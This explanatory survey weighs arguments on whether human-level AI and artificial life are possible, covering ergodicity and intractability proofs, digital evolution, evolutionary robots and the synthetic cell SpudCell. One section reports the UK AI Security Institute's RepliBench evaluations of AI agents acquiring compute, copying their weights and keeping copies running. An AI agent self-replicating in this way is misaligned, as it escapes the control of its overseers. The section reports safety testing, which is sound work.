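In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argued that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates the argument and answers its critics. Computers run algorithms, they say, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment, which keeps evolving, never settles into equilibrium and has no fixed set of possible states. Because mathematicians can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no program can reproduce what these systems do.

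The formal part of their case concerns *ergodicity*. A process X(t) is ergodic if its average over a long time, along one history, equals its average across all possible histories:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T grows

They illustrate how this condition can fail with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average across all players grows by 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a fall of about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with £100, the average after 20 rounds is about £265, while a player with ten wins and ten losses has about £35. The average across players is therefore almost useless for predicting how a typical player will do.

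Machine learning depends on a related assumption. Training adjusts a model *f* to reduce its average error on *n* examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ measures how far the model's output for xᵢ is from the correct output yᵢ. This average is a good estimate of future error if future examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith hold that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the examples will always come from a different distribution, and good results in training guarantee nothing about later performance.

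Landgrebe and Smith conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible, which is a much larger claim than that nothing guarantees a model's later performance. The smaller claim is true, but a model can do well on new data without a guarantee. A simple gamble can be non-ergodic and still very easy to model, and any program that knew the rules could work out that a player should not stake everything on it. Landgrebe and Smith warn that this example does not carry over to real complex systems, which lack recurring patterns. If so, the lack of patterns makes modelling hard, rather than non-ergodicity, and they would have to show that human behaviour has too few patterns for a machine to exploit. It clearly has some, because they accept that language models have captured mostly correct syntax.

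They also say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they are strict materialists about the brain. So at least one physical system copes with an open world without a complete mathematical model of it. They therefore have to explain why no program could do the same, and their explanation is that computers, unlike brains, can only run models. If that is right, it counts against computers, but not obviously against a brain-like organ grown from living cells, even though they state their conclusion for all machines.

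Landgrebe and Smith set out their critics' more theoretical reply in three steps. First, the brain is a finite physical system. Second, physical laws govern how it changes, and in quantum mechanics a closed system evolves according to U(t) = exp(−iHt/ħ), where H, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy and interactions. Third, by the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system. Deutsch's universal computer was a quantum computer, because an ordinary one could not simulate quantum systems perfectly. The critics conclude that nothing in principle prevents a computer from simulating a brain.

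Landgrebe and Smith have three answers:

- The principle is a conjecture about physics, and no one has proved it.
- To use it, someone would need H and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can obtain these.
- Even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single history of a non-ergodic system, and would not predict an open environment.

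The conjecture is unproved. The answer about 10²⁶ particles is convincing against copying a particular brain atom by atom, but Landgrebe and Smith say themselves that they do not consider a complex system's behaviour uncomputable once its dynamics are known. This concedes most of what the possibility premise needs and moves the dispute to whether the techniques are within reach. A builder also may not need so much detail, because two brains can both be intelligent though their states always differ. Landgrebe and Smith object that intelligence depends on the whole system, as the effects of psychoactive drugs show, but a person who has drunk two glasses of wine still has general intelligence. The answer about a single history would also rule out human intelligence, because every human being is a single history and cannot predict an open environment either.

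Some defenders of AI appeal to theorems showing that a neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Landgrebe and Smith rightly reply that the theorems don't establish whether training will find the right network, and that they apply only to a fixed function. They also dispute the benchmark evidence, but admit that faulty benchmarks do not prove AGI impossible.

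*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts skeptical arguments by what they claim about human-level language: no computer could compute it, computing it would take too long, models could not learn it from a feasible amount of data, models could not represent it, or it is not computation at all. Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many rest on the claim about learning. He does not discuss Landgrebe and Smith, but their argument also rests on that claim, since they accept that networks can represent very complicated functions and deny that anyone could obtain the right one.

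### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues state the claim about learning explicitly and offer a proof. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a program could in principle behave like a person. But they deny that anyone could find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

Their imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of at most *n* binary digits, with something a person might do in it. For every situation, some set B_s of the possible behaviours B is human-like. She has to find a program A, no longer than a limit K, that satisfies

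Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. She also needs only a modest chance, δ(n), of finding such a program. Suppose 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like, *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/n. Guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time, so a program that succeeds 26 per cent of the time is good enough.

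Other conditions also make her task easier. Her data contain no errors or bias, she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. Under the theorem, her task is still *intractable*, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. For *n* = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. Like most results of this kind, the theorem rests on assumptions, such as P ≠ NP, that computer scientists widely believe but have not proved.

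The proof shows that a fast solution to Dr Ingenia's problem would also solve a puzzle known to be intractable. In the puzzle, called Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives examples that pair a string *x* with a single digit *y* and must tell which of two cases holds: either a short, fast program can predict *y* from *x* perfectly, or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara's work implies that this is intractable, even though the two cases are very different.

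Suppose a fast learning method M could do what Dr Ingenia wants. We could give it the puzzle's examples, with *x* as the situation and *y* as the behaviour, and test the program it produces on fresh examples. We could repeat this many times and keep the best program. If that program clearly beats chance, a perfect predictor exists, and if it doesn't, none does. M would therefore let us solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so M cannot exist.

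Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys", and that claims that AGI is inevitable in the foreseeable future are false. They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed must have a tractable procedure for carrying it out.

The flaw is in the step where M receives the puzzle's examples. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the meaning of *D* changes there. Van Rooij and colleagues use *D* for the distribution of human behaviour when they describe the problem, but in their proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on the puzzle's examples. It would then not solve the puzzle, and there would be no contradiction. The proof does show that no method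 can quickly learn every such distribution, but computer scientists already broadly knew that.

To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof still works, and it now implies that no program can feasibly learn to classify the photographs, which programs have already learned to do. It would even apply to learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

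A problem can be intractable in general but easy in the case someone cares about. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A learning method can have built-in tendencies, or *inductive biases*, that suit such structure, as the design of some neural networks suits images. Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, because they gave Dr Ingenia easy conditions. Guerzhoy replies that they made her task easier in some ways but may have made it harder in another, by requiring her to be able to learn any possible distribution.

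To repair the proof, someone would need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that some interesting part of it is hard to learn. Finding a part that nobody could learn would not be enough. People can encrypt messages with a secret random key, for example, and no amount of data would let a machine predict the result without the key, but the machine could still have general intelligence. Guerzhoy's criticism seems to me decisive against the proof, though he does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

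In the 2026 paper he adds an argument from evolution. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that use language. If no physical process could do that tractably, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is suggestive, but evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, and it did not learn from examples of human behaviour. We also can't infer much from one success about how the computation needed grows with the size of the problem, which is what intractability is about.

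### What each argument would rule out

| Argument | If sound, it rules out | It leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and metabolism | Life in software | Synthetic cells, and on some versions robots |
| Chinese room | A mind produced merely by running a program | Human-level ability, and thinking machines of another kind |
| Landgrebe and Smith | General capability in any computer | Artificial life made from chemicals |
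| Van Rooij and colleagues | A fast method sure to learn human-like behaviour from examples | Human-level machines built by another route, or very capable ones that don't behave like people |

Only Landgrebe and Smith's argument would rule out human-level AI on a computer, and it depends on treating the lack of a guarantee as an impossibility. The Ingenia theorem would not refute the possibility premise even if its proof were repaired, because it is about whether engineers have a feasible method. Nobody has proved that a human-level program is possible either. Guerzhoy thinks that if a human-level language system ever appears, someone will probably demonstrate it before anyone proves that it could exist.

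## How far artificial life has come

Artificial life is physically possible, but that does not mean anyone knows how to make it. Farmer and Belin were unsure in 1990 how many discoveries were still missing. Ten years later, after the field's seventh international conference, Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues wrote *Open Problems in Artificial Life*, which listed fourteen things that nobody could yet do or explain. They modelled it on David Hilbert's list of unsolved mathematical problems from the start of the twentieth century. Thomas Ray, who built Tierra, co-wrote the paper.

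Several of the fourteen problems test directly whether the techniques exist:

- make a molecular "proto-organism" in the laboratory from scratch;
- produce the transition to life in an artificial chemistry, a computer model whose simple objects collide and react as molecules do;
- simulate a single-celled organism over its entire life cycle;
- determine what is inevitable in the open-ended evolution of life;
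- show intelligence and mind emerging in an artificial living system.

The proto-organism is the most clearly specified problem on the list. It should be an enclosed biochemical system that carries information in primitive genes, gets its energy from simple chemicals or light, copies itself, evolves and dies. Its surroundings should supply only simple forms of energy and material. Other problems are vaguer, and Bedau and colleagues admitted that they often could not state a challenge precisely enough to measure progress on it. The list is still a better way to judge progress than asking whether a system is "alive", because people can check whether it feeds on simple chemicals without first agreeing on what life is.

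### Tierra and Avida

Artificial life has its longest record in software. Ray started Tierra in 1990 with a single program of 80 instructions that he had written by hand. The program calculates its length by locating marker patterns at its beginning and end, then allocates a free block of memory of that size. It copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and starts the copy running with its own share of processor time. Ray designed a simplified machine language of only 32 instructions for Tierra, so that a randomly changed program would often still run. In an ordinary programming language, such a change would nearly always cause a crash.

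The memory in Ray's early runs held 60,000 instructions, enough for 750 copies of the ancestor. When it filled up, a routine called the "reaper" deleted programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that made errors moved up the queue. Ray added mutation by flipping random bits in the memory and by making copying slightly unreliable. Nothing in the system specified what the programs should become. Those that left more copies before the reaper deleted them became more common.

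The parasites were possible because a Tierra program finds its copying section by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern instead of using an address, and it can use a match inside a neighbour. One parasite, only 45 instructions long, reproduced so quickly that it crowded out the hosts it needed. Some hosts evolved resistance, and others evolved ways to capture a parasite's processor time and use it to copy themselves. Eventually a program evolved that could copy itself unaided with 22 instructions, just over a quarter of the ancestor's length.

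Ray had not designed any of this, and Tierra remains the best short demonstration that evolution can happen in a computer. But the runs began with a working self-copying program that he had designed, so they could not show how such a program arises.

Avida, which Chris Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown began at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, added protected memory for each program, which kept neighbours from running its code, and let researchers reward programs with extra processor time for doing useful work. In the best-known experiment, reported in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Richard Lenski, Ofria and colleagues rewarded programs for performing nine logical operations on binary numbers, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, "equals", compares two numbers digit by digit and marks where they agree. The ancestral program could copy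 itself but could not perform any of the nine operations.

They ran 50 populations from that same ancestor, and "equals" evolved in 23 of them. In another 50 populations, where only "equals" earned a reward, it never evolved. The successful populations had first evolved simpler operations, then reused their code to perform "equals".

This is a small version of Gould's thought experiment of replaying the history of life. Starting from the same ancestor, with the same rules and incentives, slightly under half the replays reached the complex result. Each run had a fixed length, and longer runs might have raised the count. Still, a strong reward for the result was not enough to produce it when the intermediate steps went unrewarded. This bears on the argument that artificial life must arrive because it is economically valuable.

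### Why digital evolution levels off

Digital worlds such as Tierra and Avida usually produce a burst of novelty and then little more than variations. In Tierra, about the only way for a program to do better is to copy itself faster, which shorter programs can do, or to exploit a neighbour. Avida also rewards programs for performing nine operations chosen by the researchers, but once a population can do them all, there are no new operations left to reward.

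Bedau and colleagues gave a deeper explanation in their 2000 list of open problems. They observed that most models of evolution start with fixed symbols and fixed rules for copying and recombining them. In nature, physical processes produced the symbols and rules, including the genetic code, and evolution then refined them. Tierra's programs can rearrange Ray's 32 instructions in any order but can never add a new kind of operation. Bedau and colleagues called for a theory of how new rules could arise without anyone specifying them in advance, but nobody has produced one that engineers can use.

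Another possibility is that the worlds are simply too small. Bedau and Norman Packard devised statistics that measure whether evolution keeps producing new components that persist because they are useful, and Alastair Channon reported in 2001 that his system, Geb, passed their test. Geb's creatures have neural networks for brains and compete with one another, with no list of tasks to complete. Channon (2019), in *Maximum Individual Complexity Is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, then tested the effect of size. If he enlarged only the world, or only the permitted size of the brains, complexity hit a ceiling. If he enlarged both together, it kept rising, but only with the logarithm of the size:

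C ≈ a + b log N

Here C is the complexity of the most complex creature, N is the smaller of the two limits (on population and on brain size), and a and b are constants. Raising N from a thousand to two thousand therefore adds as much complexity as raising it from a million to two million. Evolution of this kind never quite stops, but each further equal gain in complexity requires doubling N again. It is technically open-ended, but very far from producing anything as complex as a rainforest.

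### Self-copying from random code

More recent work has addressed the step that Ray skipped. In *Computational Life*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google (2024) filled a computer's memory with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible bytes were instructions, so each string contained two or three instructions on average, and the rest of its bytes did nothing. At each step the system picked two strings at random, joined them end to end, ran the result as a program that could overwrite itself, and separated the halves again. The system had no goal and no reward for copying.

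Little changed for a long time. Then, in about 40 per cent of runs within 16,000 rounds, a string appeared that copied itself over its partner, and its descendants rapidly took over the memory. This also happened when the researchers switched off random mutation, so the strings could produce copiers just by rewriting one another. But in one of the languages they tried, which had a single, very simple instruction, no self-copier arose by itself, although one that the researchers wrote by hand could spread.

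The Google experiment shows that self-copying programs can arise from random strings under suitable rules, which makes that step look easier than many people supposed, but it does not show how individuals could form. Bedau and colleagues wrote in 2000 that self-replicating programs arising in memory "seeded with random machine language instructions" would fall short of their artificial-chemistry problem unless the activity of simpler parts also produced and maintained the organisms' internal organisation and boundaries. A bacterium makes its own membrane, whereas the researchers in the Google experiment fixed each individual's length at 64 bytes, which the strings could not change.

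Other researchers now use language models to propose mutations, which are far more likely to be useful than random ones. *Digital Red Queen* (Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied this to Core War, a 1980s game in which programs fight for control of a shared memory, and one of the inspirations for Tierra. In each round a language model wrote a new program and revised it until it could beat all the earlier ones. Over many rounds the programs got better at competing against human-written programs they had never faced, and programs from independent runs came to behave more alike. The arms race steadily improved the programs towards a general-purpose strategy, whereas open-ended evolution would have to keep finding different ones. The language model had also learned from human code, so its programs owe part of their ability to people in a way that Tierra's parasites do not.

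### AI agents that might copy themselves

Farmer and Belin imagined artificial life as an infestation of computer networks. Today the obvious candidate is an AI agent, a language model that can operate a computer and carry out tasks by itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has measured whether agents have the abilities they would need to spread. In *RepliBench* (2025), Sid Black and colleagues at the Institute separately tested parts of the process in a controlled setting, such as acquiring money and computing power, obtaining a copy of the model, and keeping the copy running. The models managed many of the parts but had trouble with others, including identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly. The Institute's *Frontier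 AI Trends Report*, published at the end of 2025, found that success on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the 2025 figures probably understate what current ones can do.

These tests concern security, and an agent with a high score would not necessarily be artificial life. An agent that copied itself to another machine would do what a computer virus does, though it would be far better at getting around obstacles. Its copies would be identical, and better versions would still come from the company that trains the model. It would therefore lack the same property on Farmer and Belin's list that the virus of 1990 lacked, the ability to evolve on its own. An agent that can write and test code might gain that ability more easily than a virus that cannot, but the Institute's tests measured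 only copying.

### Robots that evolve, with help

Evolutionary robotics applies selection to the bodies and controllers of robots. In *Automatic Design and Manufacture of Robotic Lifeforms* (2000), Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack used a computer to evolve simulated machines made of bars, joints and simple neural controllers, selecting those that crawled furthest. A 3D printer then made the bodies of the best crawlers in plastic. People did little by hand except snap in the motors, and the finished robots, though odd-looking, could crawl.

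Simulated evolution tends to exploit mistakes in the simulator, producing robots that move well on screen but fail when built. Luzius Brodbeck and colleagues (2015), in *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots*, avoided this by building and testing every design instead of simulating it. A robot arm glued motorised and plain cubes together into small robots, a camera measured how far each one travelled, and a program combined and altered the best designs for the next batch of ten. After ten generations, the fastest robots moved more than twice as fast as the fastest in the first generation.

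In that experiment the children had no part in their own reproduction. The arm built them, and people supplied the arm, cubes, glue and electricity and chose speed as the criterion for selection. In biology, an organism's ability to reproduce is itself a product of selection, and nobody sets the criterion. Colonies of self-reproducing robots that live off local resources are a more ambitious possibility mentioned in the open problems. NASA's proposed Moon factory would have been one. Nobody has built anything close to it, mainly because a robot needs motors, chips and batteries, each made by an industry with thousands of specialised machines, whereas a bacterium makes all its parts inside itself from sugar and salts.

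The closest recent work avoids this difficulty by starting with finished parts. In *Robot Metabolism*, Philippe Wyder, Lipson and colleagues (2025) built bar-shaped modules that lengthen, shorten and join at the ends with magnets. Several modules can crawl together, form a pyramid and pick up another module. One pyramid used an extra bar as a walking stick and went downhill about two-thirds faster. The researchers call this growth by consuming other machines. But the robots consumed complete modules from a laboratory, and people directed most of the movements.

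Another line of work uses living tissue. In *Kinematic Self-Replication in Reconfigurable Organisms* (2021), Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston and colleagues describe putting clumps of frog cells in a dish with loose cells of the same kind. The clumps swept the loose cells into piles, and some of the piles grew into new clumps that could do the same. An evolutionary program found a parent shape, resembling Pac-Man, that kept the process going for more rounds, though still only a few. Because the frog cells were already alive, the experiment shows that people can get living material to reproduce in a new way but leaves open whether they can create it from nonliving matter.

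### Synthetic genomes and the minimal cell

Chemists and biologists have tried to make artificial life in two ways, and news reports often confuse the results. One way is to start with a living cell and replace or remove parts. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States made a bacterium's entire genome, about a million base pairs (the "letters" of DNA), from chemicals. They transplanted it into a cell of a related species, and it took control of the cell. The cell's descendants carried the synthetic genome and behaved like the species it was copied from. The DNA was artificial, but the membrane, the enzymes and the rest of the machinery that first put it to use came from a living cell.

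In 2016 the same institute produced a minimal cell, JCVI-syn3.0, by cutting a synthetic genome down to 473 genes, fewer than in any other organism known to grow by itself. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, recalled in an interview with the Hoover Institution that when the researchers first reported the cell, they did not know the function of 149 of its genes, nearly a third of the total.

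The cell copied its genome and multiplied, but individual cells varied strikingly in shape. *Genetic requirements for cell division in a genomically minimal cell* (Pelletier et al., 2021) describes some like threads and others like bubbles. Restoring seven genes produced cells that divided normally. The Venter team spent years adding and removing genes and watching the effects to identify those seven, according to the US standards institute NIST, whose scientists filmed the living cells. The team had to search this way because it did not understand cells as well as engineers understand bridges.

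The minimal cell has brought researchers closest to solving one of the problems of 2000, simulating a single-celled organism through its life. Bedau and colleagues estimated that a simulation from the molecules up would need at least 10³ times the volume and 10¹² times the duration of the large simulations of their day. That is a 10¹⁵-fold increase in computer power, or about 50 doublings, which would take a century at one doubling every two years. Zane Thornburg and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing the Genetically Minimal Cell to Life on a Computer in 4D*, simulated a full cycle of growth and division sooner by tracking how the cell's molecules move and react instead of following every atom. However, their model takes many reaction rates from measurements and lacks the evolution that the original problem also required.

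None of this meets the specification for a proto-organism. The 2000 list already mentioned researchers who were paring down simple bacteria, and described their approach as one that might point the way to a solution "while not constituting one".

### How SpudCell works

The other approach starts without a cell. In July 2026 Adamala and her colleagues announced SpudCell, which they had assembled from purified, non-living components. SpudCell had no living host to receive a genome, so some press accounts were wrong to call it a genome transplant, a term that describes the 2010 experiment. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *« SpudCell », quand la cellule devient un système d’ingénierie* correctly notes that the Venter researchers simplified an existing cell, whereas the Minnesota team tried to rebuild a cell's functions from separate parts.

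Earlier attempts had combined some of these functions. *Reconstituting alternative life using the test-bed of cell-free systems*, a 2025 review, describes one design whose membranes expanded and pinched when an internal reaction changed the acidity. The daughters stayed attached until someone separated them with a laser, and the division worked only once.

A SpudCell is a liposome, a tiny sac with a fatty membrane. It contains 36 purified proteins, along with ribosomes and other molecules, that together read DNA and make the proteins it encodes. Hunt, in *Scientists say they have built a cell from scratch*, puts the full ingredient list at "150 to 200 molecules", which must mean kinds of molecule, since each sac contains many copies of each. The genome has about 90,000 base pairs, compared with 4.6 million in the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and sits on seven rings of DNA called plasmids.

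The clearest technical account is *SpudCell, what is that?* by Calles, an engineer whose organisation, b.next, develops tools for the same field. The cycle has four parts.

The researchers feed SpudCell by adding "feeder cells", smaller sacs that contain the same mixture but no genome. SpudCell's DNA encodes a protein, alpha-hemolysin, that inserts itself into the membrane and carries a chemical tag. The tag sticks to nickel-bearing molecules on the feeder, the two membranes fuse, and the feeder's contents enter SpudCell. The same protein also forms pores that let in small molecules from the surrounding liquid.

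The cell grows by fusing with feeders, each of which adds its membrane and contents. The amount of hemolysin the cell makes limits how fast it feeds, which links its growth to its genes.

An enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria copies the plasmids that make up the genome. Nothing sorts the copies, so each daughter cell gets whichever ones happen to be on its side when the cell divides.

Natural cells divide using a cytoskeleton, an internal scaffold of protein fibres, which SpudCell lacks. Instead, SpudCell makes a second version of hemolysin with a different tag. A linking molecule and then a bulky protein, streptavidin, attach to this tag from outside the cell. As the proteins crowd together on the surface, they push one another apart and bend the membrane until a daughter cell buds off. Adamala took the idea from work by the biophysicist Reinhard Lipowsky, according to Quanta Magazine's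 *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides*.

The team kept populations going for about five generations of roughly 12 hours each, at 30 °C. *E. coli* can divide every half hour, so it could in principle go through 120 generations in the same 60 hours. The headlines also blurred how the cells divided in these runs. Calles explains that the researchers pushed them through a filter with tiny holes, which broke them up more reliably than crowding did. They showed the genetically encoded division in separate experiments, with parent cells fastened to magnetic beads so that only daughters would float free. SpudCell has therefore done each part of the cycle, but it relied on people for division in the five-generation runs.

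The researchers also tested selection. They made a variant that produced more hemolysin and therefore ate faster, and mixed it with the original. After five generations the variant made up about 60 per cent of the population, or 70 per cent when food was scarce. The University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* says the variant "outcompeted" the original, which is a strong word for a lead of 60 to 40. The experiment shows that a gene affected how many descendants a synthetic cell left, but it doesn't show evolution in the full sense, because the researchers designed the variant themselves. The enzyme that copies the DNA is so accurate that it hardly ever makes a useful mistake, and Adamala told Quanta Magazine that they would need a less accurate one.

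### What SpudCell cannot do

Adamala does not claim to have created life. She told Science News (*No, SpudCells aren’t alive*) that the cells are "obviously not living", though in Zimmer and Hernandez's (2026) New York Times report she was only "hesitant" to call them alive, because life is not a yes-or-no matter. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told Hunt that Adamala had constructed a cell but not created life. Endy had an incentive to claim more, since he co-founded Biotic, the nonprofit that will develop SpudCell.

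Scientists outside the project decline to call SpudCell alive mostly because it cannot sustain itself. Jack Szostak, who studies the origin of life and supervised Adamala's doctorate, praised the work but pointed out that the cells cannot make their own ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins. The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch called it a tour de force but warned against overselling something that is not self-sustaining. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London said it was a milestone towards creating life in the laboratory, but not yet the creation of life.

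Set against the proto-organism of 2000, the result looks like this.

| The 2000 list asks for | SpudCell |
|---|---|
| An enclosed system with primitive genes | Has a membrane and a genome of seven plasmids |
| Energy from simple chemicals or light | Has no metabolic genes; needs energy-rich molecules ready-made |
| Simple material from its surroundings | Needs feeders containing finished proteins and *E. coli* ribosomes |
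| Self-replication | Copies its DNA, but cannot make ribosomes or many other parts |
| Evolution | Undergoes selection between variants that people made |

SpudCell's largest gap is that it has to be supplied with ribosomes. Calles estimates that making ribosomes and the RNA molecules that work with them might take another hundred genes or so. The absence of genes that a living cell needs is part of the reason SpudCell's genome is smaller than the 113,000 base pairs that biologists had thought such a cell might need, a comparison the University of Minnesota makes in its announcement.

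The reason the cells fail after five rounds is uncertain. Scientific American's *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* reports that protein production falters, and the bioengineer Michael Jewett suggests that repeated division may leave each cell with too few ribosomes. The loss of plasmids may also contribute. After five generations, only about 30 per cent of the cells still had all seven. If the loss was steady, about 79 per cent of complete cells kept the full set in each generation (0.79⁵ ≈ 0.3), and only about 9 per cent of cells would have it after ten. Natural bacteria very rarely lose their chromosome.

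Some scientists doubt that SpudCell does as much as its makers claim. The biophysicist Cees Dekker, of Delft University of Technology, told Live Science's *Scientists just created the most lifelike cell ever made in a lab* that he had substantial technical questions about how robust the findings were. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *بعد نجاح تخليق خلية شبه حية... ماذا يخبئ المستقبل؟*, he later said that he did not find the study convincing and that only one of the 36 genes the team had put in was active during the experiments. His criticism is plausible because the feeders deliver most of the same proteins ready-made, so a cell might go on eating and dividing while most of its genome did nothing, provided the hemolysin gene worked. Calles, however, thinks the data support the main claims, including that the cells regenerate some of their own components.

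The team posted the paper on the preprint server bioRxiv on 2 July 2026, before peer review. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the journal *Cell* rejected it, and that Adamala told a later meeting in Philadelphia that another journal was reviewing it. One rejection is weak evidence against a result, since editors often turn down sound papers, but for now the figures above are the team's own and peer review has not confirmed them.

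### From parts to a whole

Other laboratories have made progress on several of the missing parts separately. *A synthetic cell with integrated DNA self-replication and lipid biosynthesis* describes liposomes that both copy DNA and make membrane material, which SpudCell has to get from its feeders. *PURE makes PURE* describes a protein-making mixture rebuilt from proteins it had produced itself. Ribosomes are harder to reproduce because *E. coli*'s have more than 50 proteins as well as long strands of RNA, all of which must fold and fit together in the right order. The biophysicist Jamie Williamson told Science News that about a third of a bacterium's ribosomes are making parts for more ribosomes. *A self-replicating artificial module-genome that generates bacterial chromosome replication system in vitro* says that getting ribosomes to reproduce in a protein-making mixture "remains challenging",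 and it doesn't work yet.

Even a complete set of parts might not make a cell. Adamala's team spent years adjusting concentrations so that systems from different laboratories would work together in the same sac. Blackiston, who worked on the frog-cell clumps, warns that small errors in biology quickly become catastrophic. Natural cells have layers of repair and quality control that SpudCell lacks. However, researchers know every component of SpudCell, so they can change one at a time and see what happens, which they cannot do with the minimal cell's unexplained genes.

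*Towards synthesis of a minimal cell* (2006) called a self-copying, evolving chemical system, fed only on small molecules, "now conceivable" through the stepwise combination of existing work. Twenty years later, the steps have proved real and numerous. Farmer and Belin were unsure whether artificial life would need a few broad breakthroughs or a long series of piecemeal discoveries. In chemistry, at least, the record favours the long series. No step has yet proved impossible, which is encouraging for anyone who expects artificial life eventually, but someone still has to fund and carry out each remaining step.

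## How far strong AI has come

People building synthetic cells know which parts they still lack, but nobody has a comparable list for strong AI, here meaning human-level ability, because there is no agreed account of what a mind is made of. Around 1990, those who hoped to build a mind from the bottom up were considering four main approaches: layered robots, evolved controllers, artificial neural networks and copied brains. Neural networks led to today's systems, but became less like the brain as they developed.

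### Layered robots and evolved controllers

A typical robot of the early 1980s took in a scene, updated an internal map, planned a path and only then moved. This was slow, and it failed when the map was wrong. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology divided the controller by behaviour instead. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and the one above that sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors. A higher layer could override a lower one's signals, but the lower one kept working if the higher one failed. A later robot, Genghis, walked on six legs over rough ground under the control of 57 small machines, none of which contained a description of walking. Bedau explains that one trick of this kind of robotics is to let the physical environment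 generate as much of the behaviour as possible.

Brooks proposed to work up towards human intelligence by adding layers. The method produced household appliances and robots with roughly insect-level abilities. iRobot, a company he co-founded, sold millions of Roomba vacuum cleaners, and the early models navigated mostly by reacting to their surroundings. But engineers had to write each layer by hand and make it work with every layer beneath it, and nobody extended the method to language. Recent robots owe their flexibility to large trained networks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a success rate of 96 per cent.

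Other researchers evolve the controller, as Lipson and Pollack did for their plastic crawlers. They usually use a genetic algorithm, which encodes each candidate as an artificial chromosome, such as a list of the connection strengths in a robot's control network. The algorithm produces new candidates from those that score best by making random changes and splicing together pieces of two parents.

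Each trial provides very little information, however. A robot that falls over gets a low score, but the score doesn't show which connection was at fault. Random changes can improve a hundred connections in a reasonable time, but for a hundred billion they are far slower than a method that calculates a useful change to every connection at once.

Evolutionary search is still useful for finding short programs. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network that attempts the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. AlexNot evolves programs that describe these examples as compactly as possible. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles, far below human performance,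 at a cost of only $0.000035 each.

### Networks and copied brains

An artificial neuron is a crude sketch of a real one. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

In the 1980s a group of psychologists and computer scientists, the connectionists, argued that thought arises from large numbers of neuron-like units working in parallel. They popularised backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in a network's output to calculate how much each weight contributed. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, objected in *The Recent Excitement about Neural Networks* (1989) that real neurons are unlikely to learn this way, because they have no obvious means of sending the error back. Engineers kept using the procedure because it worked. A smaller community built networks closer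 to biology, whose units fire in brief pulses. Intel's Hala Point, a research machine announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion of these units, but none of the leading AI systems uses them.

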